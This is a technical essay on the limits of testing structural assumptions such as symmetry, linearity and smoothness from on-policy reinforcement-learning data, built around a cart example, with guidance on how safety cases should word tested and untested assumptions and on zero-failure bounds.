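The version for continuous states estimates the probability density of recorded transitions with a neural network. It counts a transformed transition as present if its density is above a cutoff. Angelotti and colleagues set the cutoff so that 90% of the original transitions exceed it, so data with a perfectly symmetric distribution would score about 0.9.

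The method was tested on a grid whose edges wrap around and on two standard control tasks. In CartPole, a sliding cart balances a pole, and in Acrobot, an agent swings up a two-link pendulum. All the data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random.

| Environment | Proposed transformation | True symmetry? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Reverse time and direction | Yes | 0.6 |
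| Grid | Reverse direction and adjust the destination | Yes | 0.4 |
| Grid | Shift the position | Yes | 0.5 |
| Grid | Three incorrect transformations | No | 0.0 |
| CartPole | Mirror states and actions | Yes | 0.80 |
| CartPole | Shift along the track | Yes | 0.25 |
| CartPole | Three incorrect transformations | No | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Acrobot | Mirror states and actions | Yes | 0.86 |
| Acrobot | Reverse only the action | No | 0.35 |
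| Acrobot | Two other incorrect transformations | No | 0.00 |

The true symmetries of the grid hold exactly, so a score of 0.4 means that 60% of the transformed transitions start from a state and action that the log doesn't contain. The algorithm counts these transitions as violations. For a cart that stays between positions 0 and 4, every transformed transition lies beyond position 6, so the score is zero whether or not the track is symmetric.

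In the finite case, the analyst can correct this by counting only the transformed transitions whose starting state and action are in the log. Each true symmetry of the grid would then score 1. For the cart, the corrected score would be undefined (zero divided by zero), as it should be, because there is nothing to compare.

A test can also accept a false symmetry. The false symmetry in Acrobot scored higher than the true shift symmetry in CartPole, so no single threshold classifies both correctly. Angelotti and colleagues warn that a transformation that changes only a few of the numbers describing a transition can score highly because the result is still close to the original data. Reversing only the action in Acrobot is one such transformation.

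On the grid, adding transitions from the true symmetries made the learned transition model more accurate, while adding transitions from the false ones made it less accurate. The algorithm checks only transitions, not rewards. If the cart moved identically on both halves of the track, the algorithm would accept the mirror symmetry given a log that covered the whole track, even though the rewards at the two ends differ by 15.

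### Comparing learned models

Another approach is to fit a model to the log and test the model for symmetry. Pinneri, Bechtle and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Data Augmentation for Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a model f that predicts the next state, and look for shifts u such that

f(s + u, a) ≈ s′ + u

for recorded transitions from s to s′. Their algorithm widens the range of shifts as long as the prediction error stays small, and adds shifted copies of the data. In a simulated arena with a moving point, it learned to shift positions by up to the size of the arena and to leave velocities alone, which is correct. When the researchers added noise to the data from the right half, the algorithm stopped making large horizontal shifts.

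The training trajectories in that experiment started at random points throughout the arena, so the model had data from most of the places the shifts led to. In an unvisited region, the same check would test only how the model extrapolates. The straight line fitted to the cart's costs predicts −0.13 at position 0 and 11.87 at position 10, so it fails the mirror check. A model whose only input is the distance from position 5 passes by construction. Both models fit the readings between 0 and 4 about equally well, so the result of the check depends entirely on which model the analyst chose.

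Chang and colleagues train two models to predict the next state, and in some versions the reward, from the transitions that the agent has stored. One model is equivariant, so it must obey the symmetry, and the other is unconstrained. Their predictions should agree where the symmetry holds, but they differ where it fails, because there the equivariant model cannot fit every member of an orbit at once. The algorithm labels unusually large disagreements as violations and trains a gate λ(s, a) on these labels. The agent uses a symmetric value function where λ = 0 and an ordinary one where λ = 1.

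If the cart visited positions 4 and 6 equally often, an equivariant predictor trained on squared error would predict a cost of 6.3 at both, and an accurate unconstrained predictor would differ from it by 1.5 at each. If 90% of the visits were to position 4, the equivariant prediction would be 5.1, and the disagreement would be 0.3 at position 4 and 2.7 at position 6. A flag at position 6 alone would therefore mean only that the cart goes there less often, not that position 6 is abnormal. The cutoff for a flag also depends on the other disagreements in the data, so it does not control the rate of false alarms as a significance level does.

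Chang and colleagues bound the error that remains after gating. Let ε_R(s, a) be the difference between the true reward and its average over the orbit. Let ε_P(s, a) be the corresponding difference for transitions, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. If V_max is the largest possible value, define

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γV_max ε_P(s, a).

The optimal values in the gated model then differ from the true ones by at most

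max over (s, a) of (1 − λ(s, a)) · δ(s, a) / (1 − γ).

If the gate equals 1 at every violation, the bound is zero. Otherwise it can be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, so any two values differ by at most 200. An unflagged transition difference of 0.01 then gives a bound of 198.

In their experiments, the gated agents learned quickly and handled broken symmetry well. In a grid world without obstacles, the gate stayed near zero and the agent did as well as a fully symmetric one. With more obstacles, the fully symmetric agent deteriorated fastest, while the gated agent kept performing well. The gated agent also did best when the obstacles only reduced the reward, and when moves were partly random. With a simulated robot arm, fully symmetric learning became unstable or collapsed, but gated learning remained stable. Full symmetry was still slightly better for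 a simulated swimmer whose dynamics are almost exactly symmetric. These comparisons measure the reward that agents earned, so they are only indirect evidence that the flags are accurate. The agents were also exploring as they learned, so their stored transitions came from many versions of the policy and covered far more than a cautious agent's log would.

If the cart stays between 0 and 4, the data include only one member of each orbit, so the equivariant predictor never has to fit two different costs with one value. Both predictors can fit the readings well, which leaves no violations in the gate's training data. At position 10, the equivariant predictor gives the cost at position 0, while the unconstrained one extrapolates in a way that depends on its architecture. If it extrapolates in a straight line, the two predictions differ by almost 12, but they would differ by the same amount if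 the track were symmetric. The gate's output at position 10 is also an extrapolation, because its labels all come from visited positions.

Extending the visits to position 6 may not lower the bound. Suppose the gate then correctly flags everything between 4 and 6, the cart's movements are symmetric, and γ = 0.9. The bound depends on the largest unflagged violation, which is at the two ends of the track, where each cost differs from the orbit's average by 7.5. This gives a bound of 7.5/(1 − 0.9) = 75, the same as before the gate flagged anything.

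## Failures that on-policy data cannot reveal

The cart's records can't show that its track lacks mirror symmetry, because a symmetric track could produce the same records with the same probabilities. The same argument applies to linearity and smoothness. A weaker version applies to places the cart seldom reaches and patterns too fine for it to sample.

### Two environments with the same records

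Let R(r | s, a) be the probability of receiving reward r after action a in state s. The probability of a trajectory is then a product:

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · R(r₀ | s₀, a₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

Suppose environments M and M′ have the same starting distribution, and the same rewards and transitions at every state and action that the policy reaches in M. A trajectory's probability is the product of its starting-state, action, reward and transition probabilities. For any trajectory that can occur in M, these are all the same in M′, so the trajectory is equally likely in both environments. The probabilities of these trajectories add up to 1, so no other trajectory can occur in M′. The two environments are therefore observationally equivalent under this policy.

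Now take any test, and let φ(D) be the probability that it rejects after seeing the records D. Its overall rejection probability in M is the average of φ(D) over the distribution of D. That distribution is the same in M′, so the average is the same too. If the assumption holds in M and fails in M′, then

power in M′ = rejection probability in M ≤ size.

The standard test for an added x² term rejects linearity with the same probability for every straight line, so its power here is exactly 5%, equal to its size.

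The proof doesn't depend on the amount of data or how φ works, so it also applies to neural networks, tests that stop early and tests on a billion episodes. It still holds if the policy changes in response to the records, provided every version stays where the two environments agree.

It is easy to construct such pairs for the cart by changing the cost only at positions it never visits:

| Assumption | Track where it holds | Track where it fails | Costs at position 10 |
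|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | 1.2x throughout | 1.2x up to position 6, then rising by 2.2 per metre | 12 and 16 |
| Lipschitz cost with L = 1.4 | The true cost up to position 4, then constant | The true cost throughout | 4.8 and 15 |
| Mirror symmetry | The true cost up to position 5, then its mirror image | The true cost throughout | 0 and 15 |

If the visited costs satisfy a Lipschitz bound, the McShane–Whitney theorem guarantees that a track of the first kind exists. In all three pairs, position 10 is safe on one track and unsafe on the other, so the records don't show whether it is safe or whether the structural assumption holds.

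Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, say that a test has "power limited by size" when its power never exceeds its size under any alternative. The linearity test does better than that because it can detect tracks that bend between 0 and 4, but it can't guarantee power above its size against every nonlinear track. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* makes the general point that if two hypotheses share a distribution, no test at level α can guarantee power above α.

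McCormick (2026), in *Position*, proves a similar result for anyone who must give a single answer. Suppose an analyst uses the records to decide whether position 10 is safe, and says "safe" with probability p on one track of a pair. The probability is also p on the other track, so the two error probabilities are 1 − p and p, and at least one is 1/2 or more. This is true at every sample size, so more data of the same kind can't help.

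### A bump where there are no data

The tracks in the table have kinks or flat stretches, which an engineer might dismiss as artificial. Another proposition of McCormick's shows that the change can be perfectly smooth. Let f be any function from a class 𝓕, and let U be an open region that contains no data. The proof has two steps:

1. Choose a ball inside U and a smooth "bump" φ that equals 1 at some point in the ball and 0 everywhere outside it.
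2. Define g = f + hφ for any height h other than zero. The functions f and g agree at every visited point and differ by h at the chosen one.

Such bumps are infinitely differentiable, so assuming that cost is infinitely differentiable doesn't rule them out. Their height h is also unlimited. The result requires that adding a bump to a function in 𝓕 gives another function in 𝓕, which is false for straight lines. A designer who assumes linearity therefore gets a definite prediction for position 10, but only because the assumption excludes the bumps in advance.

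McCormick states the proposition for data that lie on a thin surface within a larger space. This applies to the cart if its cost depends on speed and its policy always drives at the same speed at a given position. All its records then lie on a single curve in the plane of position and speed. A bump at position 2 and twice the usual speed would not change these records, so a failure can lie at a position that the cart passes every day. An analyst who checks only the range of each variable would think the state with the bump was covered.

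McCormick's paper gives an example of how to break such a tie. When Mendel crossed round yellow peas of mixed ancestry with each other, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict this ratio, but so does a rule with no inheritance, in which every pea is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. Counting more peas from the same cross can't separate the two rules, but crossing the mixed plants with wrinkled green ones can, because Mendel's rules then predict equal numbers of all four kinds. Neural networks trained only on the first cross predicted that nearly half the peas in the second would be round and yellow, instead of a quarter.

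### States that the policy rarely reaches

The visited region also includes states the policy reaches only rarely. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the cart past position 4 in one episode out of 100,000. On-policy data could reveal a fault there but usually won't.

Let two environments differ only in places that an episode reaches with probability p. In n independent episodes, the probability of never reaching those places is (1 − p)ⁿ, and records without such a visit have the same distribution in both environments. A test can therefore tell the environments apart only when at least one visit occurs, which gives

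power ≤ size + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.00001 and n = 10,000, the chance of at least one visit is about 0.095. A test of size 0.05 can therefore have power of at most about 0.145.

| Episodes | Chance of at least one visit | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% | 100% |

Reaching 80% power takes at least 139,000 episodes, even if a single visit past position 4 is enough to detect the failure. If the cost there differs from the predicted cost by only one standard deviation of the noise, the analyst needs about eight visits, or about 800,000 episodes.

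The danger depends on how long the agent will operate compared with how long the test lasted. A fleet of carts that completes 10 million episodes will meet the gust about 100 times, but a test on 10,000 episodes would probably never have encountered it. A longer test helps in proportion to the number of episodes. For places that the policy never reaches, p is zero, the bound equals the size, and a longer test doesn't help.

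### When no state repeats

Failures can also be hidden among the states that the agent visits all the time. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows this for realizability, the assumption that the true value function belongs to the assumed class. The proof, of what the paper calls Proposition 10, uses tasks that last one step, so the value of a state is just its expected reward:

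1. An agent meets states drawn at random, with equal probability, from a set of N. The assumed class contains one function, which predicts a reward of 1/2 in every state.
2. In the first environment, a fair coin decides each reward, 0 or 1, afresh. The expected reward is 1/2 in every state, so realizability holds.
3. In the second environment, nature tosses a fair coin once for each state in advance, and that state always gives the resulting reward. The expected reward is now 0 or 1, so the prediction is wrong by 1/2 in every state.
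4. If no state appears twice in the records, the analyst sees each state's coin only once. In both environments, the rewards then look like independent tosses of a fair coin.

The two environments can be told apart only when a state repeats, because the data then show whether its reward stays the same. With n samples from N states, the probability of any repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2N), which is about 0.0005 for 1,000 samples from a billion states. If the two environments are equally likely, no method can identify the right one more than 50.025% of the time in this case. For any sample size and any margin δ > 0, there is an N large enough that no method succeeds with probability 1/2 + δ.

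This case differs from the cart's unvisited positions because the two environments here have different on-policy laws, so enough data would separate them. However, no single sample size is enough for every N. This case also differs in requiring a great many possible rules. An analyst who knew in advance which rule might have determined the rewards could check it against ten of them, since random tosses would match all ten less than one time in a thousand.

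Kraft's (1955) theorem, which Bertanha and Moreira use, also applies here. It states that a test whose lowest power exceeds its size exists if and only if every mixture of distributions from the null hypothesis is separated, by some fixed amount, from every mixture of distributions from the alternative. An equal mixture of all of Jiang's fixed rules is not easy to distinguish from coin tosses, even though each rule alone is.

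### How many repeats are enough

The problem can still be tractable when there are many states. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies confidence intervals for an expected outcome that are valid without any assumption about its shape. It assumes n independent samples and outcomes within known limits. With M equally common states, the width of these intervals can shrink towards zero only if M is much smaller than n². The narrowest possible width is then roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/√n.

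The threshold is at n² because states start to repeat when n is around √M. With a billion states, that is about 32,000 samples, so the analyst can learn something even when the log misses most of the states. Lee and Barber's method uses the states that appear at least twice. For each one, it squares the difference between the average outcome and the prediction, then subtracts the amount expected from noise. The total measures how wrong the predictions are on average, but it doesn't show which states they are wrong in.

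If states vary continuously, the probability of seeing exactly the same state twice is zero. An interval for the expected outcome that is valid under every distribution must then be wide enough to also contain the next noisy outcome. With noise like the cart's, a 95% interval would be about 2 units wide, no matter how many readings the analyst had.

Jiang points out that this difficulty, like the double sampling problem, disappears if someone can reset the system to the same state. A cart that always stops at the same five positions provides almost the same opportunity without a simulator, by returning to the same states, but an agent whose state is a camera image does not.

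Jiang also argues that the assumption itself is part of the problem. Suppose one state always gives a reward of 1 and another, equally common, always gives 0, so a constant prediction of 1/2 is wrong in both. If the agent's camera can't distinguish the two, they can be described equally well as a single state with a random reward, and the same prediction is right. Jiang therefore replaces assumptions about every single state with weaker ones about averages over naturally collected data. Data can determine such averages to any accuracy, but the assumptions cover many functions and distributions, and checking all of them can take a lot of work.

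### Smoothness as a hidden part of the test

The cart's positions may never repeat either, yet about 550 readings are enough to detect its x² term with 80% power. That calculation assumes that nearby positions have similar costs, so a reading at 2.01 can be used to estimate the cost at 2.00 in place of a repeated reading there.

Without a smoothness assumption, Jiang's construction would apply to the cart. Suppose the cart records its position to the nearest micrometre, giving about 4 million possible positions between 0 and 4. On one track, the cost is a straight line and the sensor has noise of standard deviation 0.5. On another, the sensor is perfect, but the cost jumps irregularly above and below the line from one micrometre to the next, by amounts similar to that noise. With 100 readings, the chance of a repeated position is about 0.1%, so the two sets of records almost always look alike.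 The analyst attributes the scatter to noise only because a cost that jumps like this seems implausible.

Passing a linearity test is evidence against smooth curves that bend, but not against irregular ones. In this sense, the test is a joint test of linearity and smoothness. A rejection is less ambiguous because a straight line is already smooth, so rejecting linearity doesn't require a separate smoothness assumption if the other assumptions about the data hold.

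Economists have the same problem with regression discontinuity designs, which estimate a programme's effect from a jump in outcomes at a cutoff, such as the test score below which pupils must attend summer school. Bertanha and Moreira explain that a very steep but continuous curve can look just like a jump, so a test of the effect can have no more power than its maximum false positive rate unless the researcher assumes a limit on how fast outcomes can change on either side of the cutoff.

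Moment tests can detect a nonlinear value function without any repeated states, but they detect only errors that are correlated with their test functions. This is consistent with Jiang's result, because the errors in Jiang's second environment have random signs, so their average product with a function chosen in advance is close to zero. With a billion states and a test function of average size 1, that average is typically about 0.000016, and detecting it with 80% power takes around 8 billion samples. A test based on repeated states needs only about 116,000 samples if it rejects when at least five states have repeated and every repeat has given the same reward.

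Adding more test functions doesn't remove the limitation. Omnibus tests are designed to detect every possible departure from a model, but Escanciano's *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests* (2009) shows that they have substantial power against small departures only in a finite-dimensional set of directions, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Escanciano's working paper *On the Asymptotic Power Properties of Specification Tests for Dynamic Parametric Regressions* finds the same pattern in time series, which resemble an agent's log more closely than independent samples do.

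*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), which contains Shah and Peters's proof about conditional independence tests, recommends designing tests so that a user can easily judge whether they suit a particular problem. For the cart, an analyst can follow this advice by stating which bends the test would probably detect and how smooth the cost must be for the calculation to hold.

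### Can a stronger assumption fix the continuation?

One reply to these results is that real costs follow physical laws, which often involve analytic functions. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval must agree across the whole connected range where both are defined. If the cart's cost were analytic and exactly straight from 0 to 4, it would be straight all the way to 10, with no bumps, kinks or flat stretches. This would rule out the pairs in the table.

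*ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) uses this property to justify extrapolation in a method that predicts angles, such as wind directions. It proves that two models that agree throughout the training range also agree slightly beyond it, assuming that the functions in the models are analytic and that several other conditions hold. The earlier framework it builds on assumed only that these functions have two derivatives, which is not enough by itself to guarantee this.

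They impose analyticity rather than test it, and no test on noisy readings could establish or refute it. Polynomials, which are analytic, can approximate any continuous cost curve between 0 and 4 as closely as one likes. So for any non-analytic curve and any number of readings, some polynomial is close enough to the curve that both would produce records with almost the same distribution. A test that rarely rejects analyticity for the polynomial must therefore rarely reject it for the non-analytic curve.

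Even if the function is analytic, that helps much less when the readings are inexact. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that although exact values determine the continuation completely, values known only to within some error ε put no bounds on it, however small ε is.

Chebyshev polynomials show how this happens on the cart's track. When scaled to the range from 0 to 4, they stay between −1 and 1 within it but grow very quickly outside it. At position 10, those of degree 3, 4 and 5 equal 244, 1,921 and 15,124. Adding 0.01 times the cubic to the cart's fitted line changes the cost at each visited position by at most 0.01, but raises the cost at position 10 from 11.87 to about 14.3, which is unsafe. A test designed to detect exactly this cubic would need about 54,000 readings for 80% power. Adding 0.01 times the degree-5 polynomial instead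 would raise the cost at position 10 by about 151.

Trefethen shows that also assuming the function stays within known bounds on a region of the complex plane limits the error away from the data. An error of ε in the data then becomes an error of at most about ε^α elsewhere, for some α between 0 and 1 that depends on the region and the distance from the data.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out α for readings on an interval, and prove that no other method can do meaningfully better in general. Rescale the interval to run from −1 to 1, and suppose the function is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1. Let ρ be the sum of the ellipse's two semi-axes. At a point t beyond the interval but inside the ellipse,

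α = 1 − log(t + √(t² − 1)) / log ρ.

For the cart, position 10 corresponds to t = 4. If the assumed ellipse reaches just past the end of the track, to about position 12, then ρ = 10 and α is about 0.10. Halving the error at position 10 would then require cost estimates about 1,000 times as accurate between 0 and 4. Achieving that by averaging independent readings would take about a million times as many readings. For α to reach 0.5, the ellipse would have to extend to position 64, on a track that ends at 10.

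On-policy data could refute a particular choice of ellipse and bound if the cost bent too sharply between positions 0 and 4. The data couldn't confirm a choice, because a bump in the cost beyond position 4 would break the assumption without changing the records. The reply therefore replaces linearity with another assumption about the same unvisited positions that is harder for an engineer to judge.

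### Does simplicity favour the global structure?

Another reply is that a line that stays straight to position 10 is simpler than one that bends after position 6 for no apparent reason. The Bayes factor is the usual measure of how far data support one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before seeing the data by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards.

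Compare "cost is linear everywhere" with "cost is linear only where the cart goes", and suppose that both give the same prior probabilities π(ℓ) to the possible lines ℓ between 0 and 4. Whatever happens beyond position 4 has no effect on the readings D, so under both hypotheses

P(D) = ∫ P(D | ℓ) π(ℓ) dℓ.

The Bayes factor is exactly 1 for every possible set of records, so if the designers start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the global line, they will have the same odds after a million readings. Simplicity may be a good reason for those odds, but the readings provide no further support for the global line.

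A passed test can still make the global line more probable by making other hypotheses less probable. Suppose the designers give a probability of 20% to a line that is straight everywhere, 10% to one that is straight only up to position 4, and 70% to curves that bend before that point. If the records rule out all the curves, the probability of the global line rises to 20/30, or 67%. It can't rise further, because the two remaining hypotheses keep their original odds of 2 to 1.

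The Bayes factor differs from 1 if the two hypotheses make different predictions within the visited region. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives an example from a survey of HIV infection. Of 787 blood samples, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no result. Nobody can test from these data whether the missing results resemble the others. Yet with a standard neutral prior for each hypothesis, the Bayes factor is 3.73 in favour of the claim that they do.

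The Bayes factor arises because the two priors predict different numbers of missing results, and the data show how many are missing. Gustafson shows that in large samples the Bayes factor approaches the ratio of the two prior densities at the true value of whatever the data can determine. For the cart, suppose the prior for the global line favours gentle slopes, because steep ones would imply an implausibly high cost at the end of the track, while the prior for the other hypothesis doesn't. A gentle slope between 0 and 4 would then favour the global line, but only because the priors differ. An analyst who reports a Bayes factor for an untestable assumption should therefore check what each prior predicts for the visited states.

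A preference for simplicity can also support conflicting predictions. A straight line over the whole track is simple, and so is a track whose two halves are mirror images. If the cost at position x is 1.2x between 0 and 4, the cost at position 10 would be 12 under the straight line and 0 under the mirror symmetry. McCormick accepts that a preference for simplicity often guides science well, but calls it an assumption in its own right. Someone who relies on it should say which kind of simplicity they mean, which alternatives remain without it, and what new observation would distinguish them.

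How much such a preference helps depends on how often the preferred structure is true. Gustafson calculated this for the HIV example with unlimited data, comparing an analyst who gives the untestable assumption a 50% prior probability with one who never relies on it. When the assumption held in half the cases, the first analyst's typical error was 16% smaller than the second's. When it never held, the first analyst's error was 12% larger, and no amount of data from the same survey would have revealed the mistake.

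## What a safety argument may claim after a pass or a failure

Developers often write a safety case, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. If the argument uses a structural assumption, it should state whether the assumption was tested with on-policy data and, if so, whether the data refuted it.

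| Outcome | Cart example | Wording the evidence permits | Wording that overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A straight cost line, after 1,000 readings between 0 and 4 | "The readings contradict a straight line, if the sensor is unbiased and the track did not change." | "The cost is quadratic." |
| Tested and not refuted | Cost changes by at most 1.37 per metre, after 100 readings at each of positions 0 and 4 | "The readings did not contradict this bound. The test would probably have detected an average slope above 1.41." | "We validated the bound." |
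| Never tested | Mirror symmetry, with no visits beyond 4 | "We assume symmetry for these reasons. No reading bears on it." | "Our tests found no violation of symmetry." |

The last overclaim is literally true, since a symmetry test on these data returns a p-value of 1. An assumption about the whole track usually needs two rows. For example, a Lipschitz bound from 0 to 10 is tested only up to position 4, so the argument should treat the tested and untested stretches as separate assumptions.

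### After a refutation

*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (Masten and Poirier, 2018) points out that when a test rejects, the data don't show which of its assumptions is false. For the cart, it could be the assumption that the cost line is straight, that the sensor is unbiased, that the track doesn't change or that the record is complete.

The analyst can narrow the search by checking the assumptions that can be tested separately. If the cart often stops at position 2, readings there should have the same average every day, whatever the shape of the cost curve, so a change points to drift. If average cost curves upward in the whole record but not among readings at a single speed, the missing variable is probably speed. A second, calibrated sensor can reveal bias.

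On-policy data can't distinguish between some explanations. Suppose the cart has taken enough readings for us to know the average exactly at every position x from 0 to 4, and that average is x + 0.05x². The true cost may be curved, the sensor may have a bias that varies with position, or both. Let β be the coefficient of x² in the true cost, and let b be the largest bias at any position in the range. A straight line can stay within 0.1 of the recorded curve, so the readings imply only that b is at least 0.1 − 2β.

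| Bend in the true cost (β) | Smallest bias that explains the rest (b) | Implied cost at position 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 11.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 13.1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 15.0 |

Masten and Poirier call these smallest sufficient departures the falsification frontier. The range of answers along it, here 11.9 to 15, is the falsification adaptive set. Position 10 is safe in the top two rows and unsafe in the others, and all four rows fit the readings equally well. The designers need to calibrate the sensor before they can say whether position 10 is safe.

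Masten and Poirier call this set optimistic because it assumes the smallest departure from the original model that is consistent with the data. They recommend also reporting what larger departures would imply. If the bias and β could each be up to 0.1 at the same time, the cost at position 10 could be from 11.9 to 18.1.

Relaxing a refuted assumption just enough to fit the data can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the designers assume that cost changes by at most 1 per metre, and want to predict the cost at position 2 from accurate readings of 0 at position 0 and 4.8 at position 4. The first reading implies a cost between −2 and 2, and the second implies a cost between 2.8 and 6.8. Two analysts who each used one reading would reach contradictory conclusions, and neither would notice that the bound is false. Kédagni, Li and Mourifié (2020), in *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified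 Models*, show that this can happen in a wide class of refuted models. If the designers raise the bound to 1.2, just enough to fit both readings, it implies a cost of exactly 2.4, but the true cost is 2.2.

Kédagni and colleagues propose dropping whole assumptions instead of loosening them by degrees. Their method finds every way to restore agreement with the data by dropping as few assumptions as possible, and reports all the resulting answers. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) uses this approach and finds it easier to interpret than gradual loosening. In the example, the method gives both ranges, −2 to 2 and 2.8 to 6.8. Neither includes the true cost of 2.2, because the bound of 1 per metre is wrong on both sides of position 2. With the correct bound of 2, the two readings give a range of 0.8 to 4, which includes the true cost.

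A wider uncertainty set should also allow for the fault continuing beyond where the test found it. Suppose the cart's designers learn that the slope rises from 1.1 on the inner half of the range to 1.3 on the outer half. They could add a single bend at position 2 and extend the outer line, which predicts a cost of 12.6 at position 10 and leaves it apparently safe. But nothing in the records favours a single bend, and if the slope can rise by another 0.2 in every later stretch of 2 metres, the cost at position 10 could reach 15.

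In a 1989 comparison by Heckman and Hotz, models that failed specification tests gave estimates much further from experimental results than models that passed. Masten and Poirier cite this comparison in reply to researchers who dismiss rejections because a large enough sample will reject almost any model. They also argue that some weaker version of the assumptions is always consistent with the data. A violation can still be too small to matter. If β were 0.001, enough readings would refute the straight line, but the cost at position 10 would differ from the line's prediction by only about 0.06.

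### After a pass: the breakdown value

After a pass, any claim about position 10 still depends on the assumption, but the analyst can report how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the claim. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start from a fixed conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) defines the robust region as the set of violations under which the conclusion still holds, and the breakdown point as the boundary of that region.

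For the cart, the conclusion is that position 10 is safe, and the breakdown value of the Lipschitz constant is about 1.37. After 100 readings at each of positions 0 and 4, a safety argument could read: "Position 10 is safe if cost changes by less than 1.37 per metre beyond position 4. Our readings show that the Lipschitz constant for the whole track is at least 1.17, but they set no upper limit on it."

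The gap between 1.17 and 1.37 is not a safety margin, because every constant above 1.37 fits the data too.

The breakdown value has sampling error because it depends on the estimated cost at position 4. With 100 readings at that position, a typical 95% lower limit is 1.35. Masten and Poirier recommend reporting this kind of limit beside the estimate, since the aim is to identify assumptions that are strong enough to support the conclusion.

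When two assumptions might fail, the breakdown value becomes a curve. If the sensor could read up to b too low at position 4, the cost at position 10 is at most 4.8 + b + 6L, so the conclusion needs

b + 6L ≤ 8.2.

With L = 1.3, it survives a bias of up to 0.4. With L = 1.2, it survives a bias of up to 1.

The breakdown value depends on the kind of violation. If the designers assume a steady bend, position 10 is safe only when β is below about 0.018. With 1,000 readings spread evenly between 0 and 4, a typical 95% lower limit for β is 0.028, so the data contradict the conclusion that position 10 is safe. The smoothness analysis does not settle whether it is safe, because that analysis assumes less about how the curve continues. An analyst who has run both analyses should report both results.

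Some safety cases also attach a probability to the main claim. If the designers are 80% confident that the constant is below 1.37, this argument alone supports about 80% confidence that position 10 is safe, however many readings the cart takes below 4. Further assumptions lower the figure. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in components that involve judgements about uncertain future outcomes, but suggest that using several different arguments for the same claim might reduce the confidence needed in each argument.

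### A claim that needs no structure

If a policy has had no failures in n independent episodes, a safety argument may claim with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is below about 3/n. This claim requires no assumption about linearity, smoothness or symmetry. If the failure probability is p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this 3/n rule to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen, provided n is above 30.

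After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such episodes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000. Its listed unresolved doubts include the lack of a derivation for that number and of any assessment of confidence in it.

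The rule assumes that the operators would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the cart's logger catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If every episode lasted ten minutes, the limit doesn't cover failures that take an hour to develop.

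Episodes must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Suppose the 10,000 episodes took place over 100 days, and a strong wind on any day would make all of that day's episodes fail. The evidence then amounts to 100 days without a failure, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

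An upper limit should not be used as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an old policy fails in 0.2% of episodes and a new one has had no failures in 1,000. The upper limit on the new policy's failure rate is 0.3%, so designers who treated that limit as the actual rate would keep the old policy. But a policy that fails in 0.2% of episodes would complete 1,000 without a failure only about 14% of the time, so the evidence mildly favours the new policy.

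Analysts with some prior knowledge can use conservative Bayesian inference, as in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). They consider every prior distribution consistent with what they can justify, update each one on the data, and report the least favourable result. Suppose they want to claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, but can justify only a 90% prior probability that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the claim still has a probability of at least 95.7%, and after 3,000 at least 99.3%. This method can't raise the probability that the cost line stays straight beyond position 4, because the same records would be expected if the line bent there.

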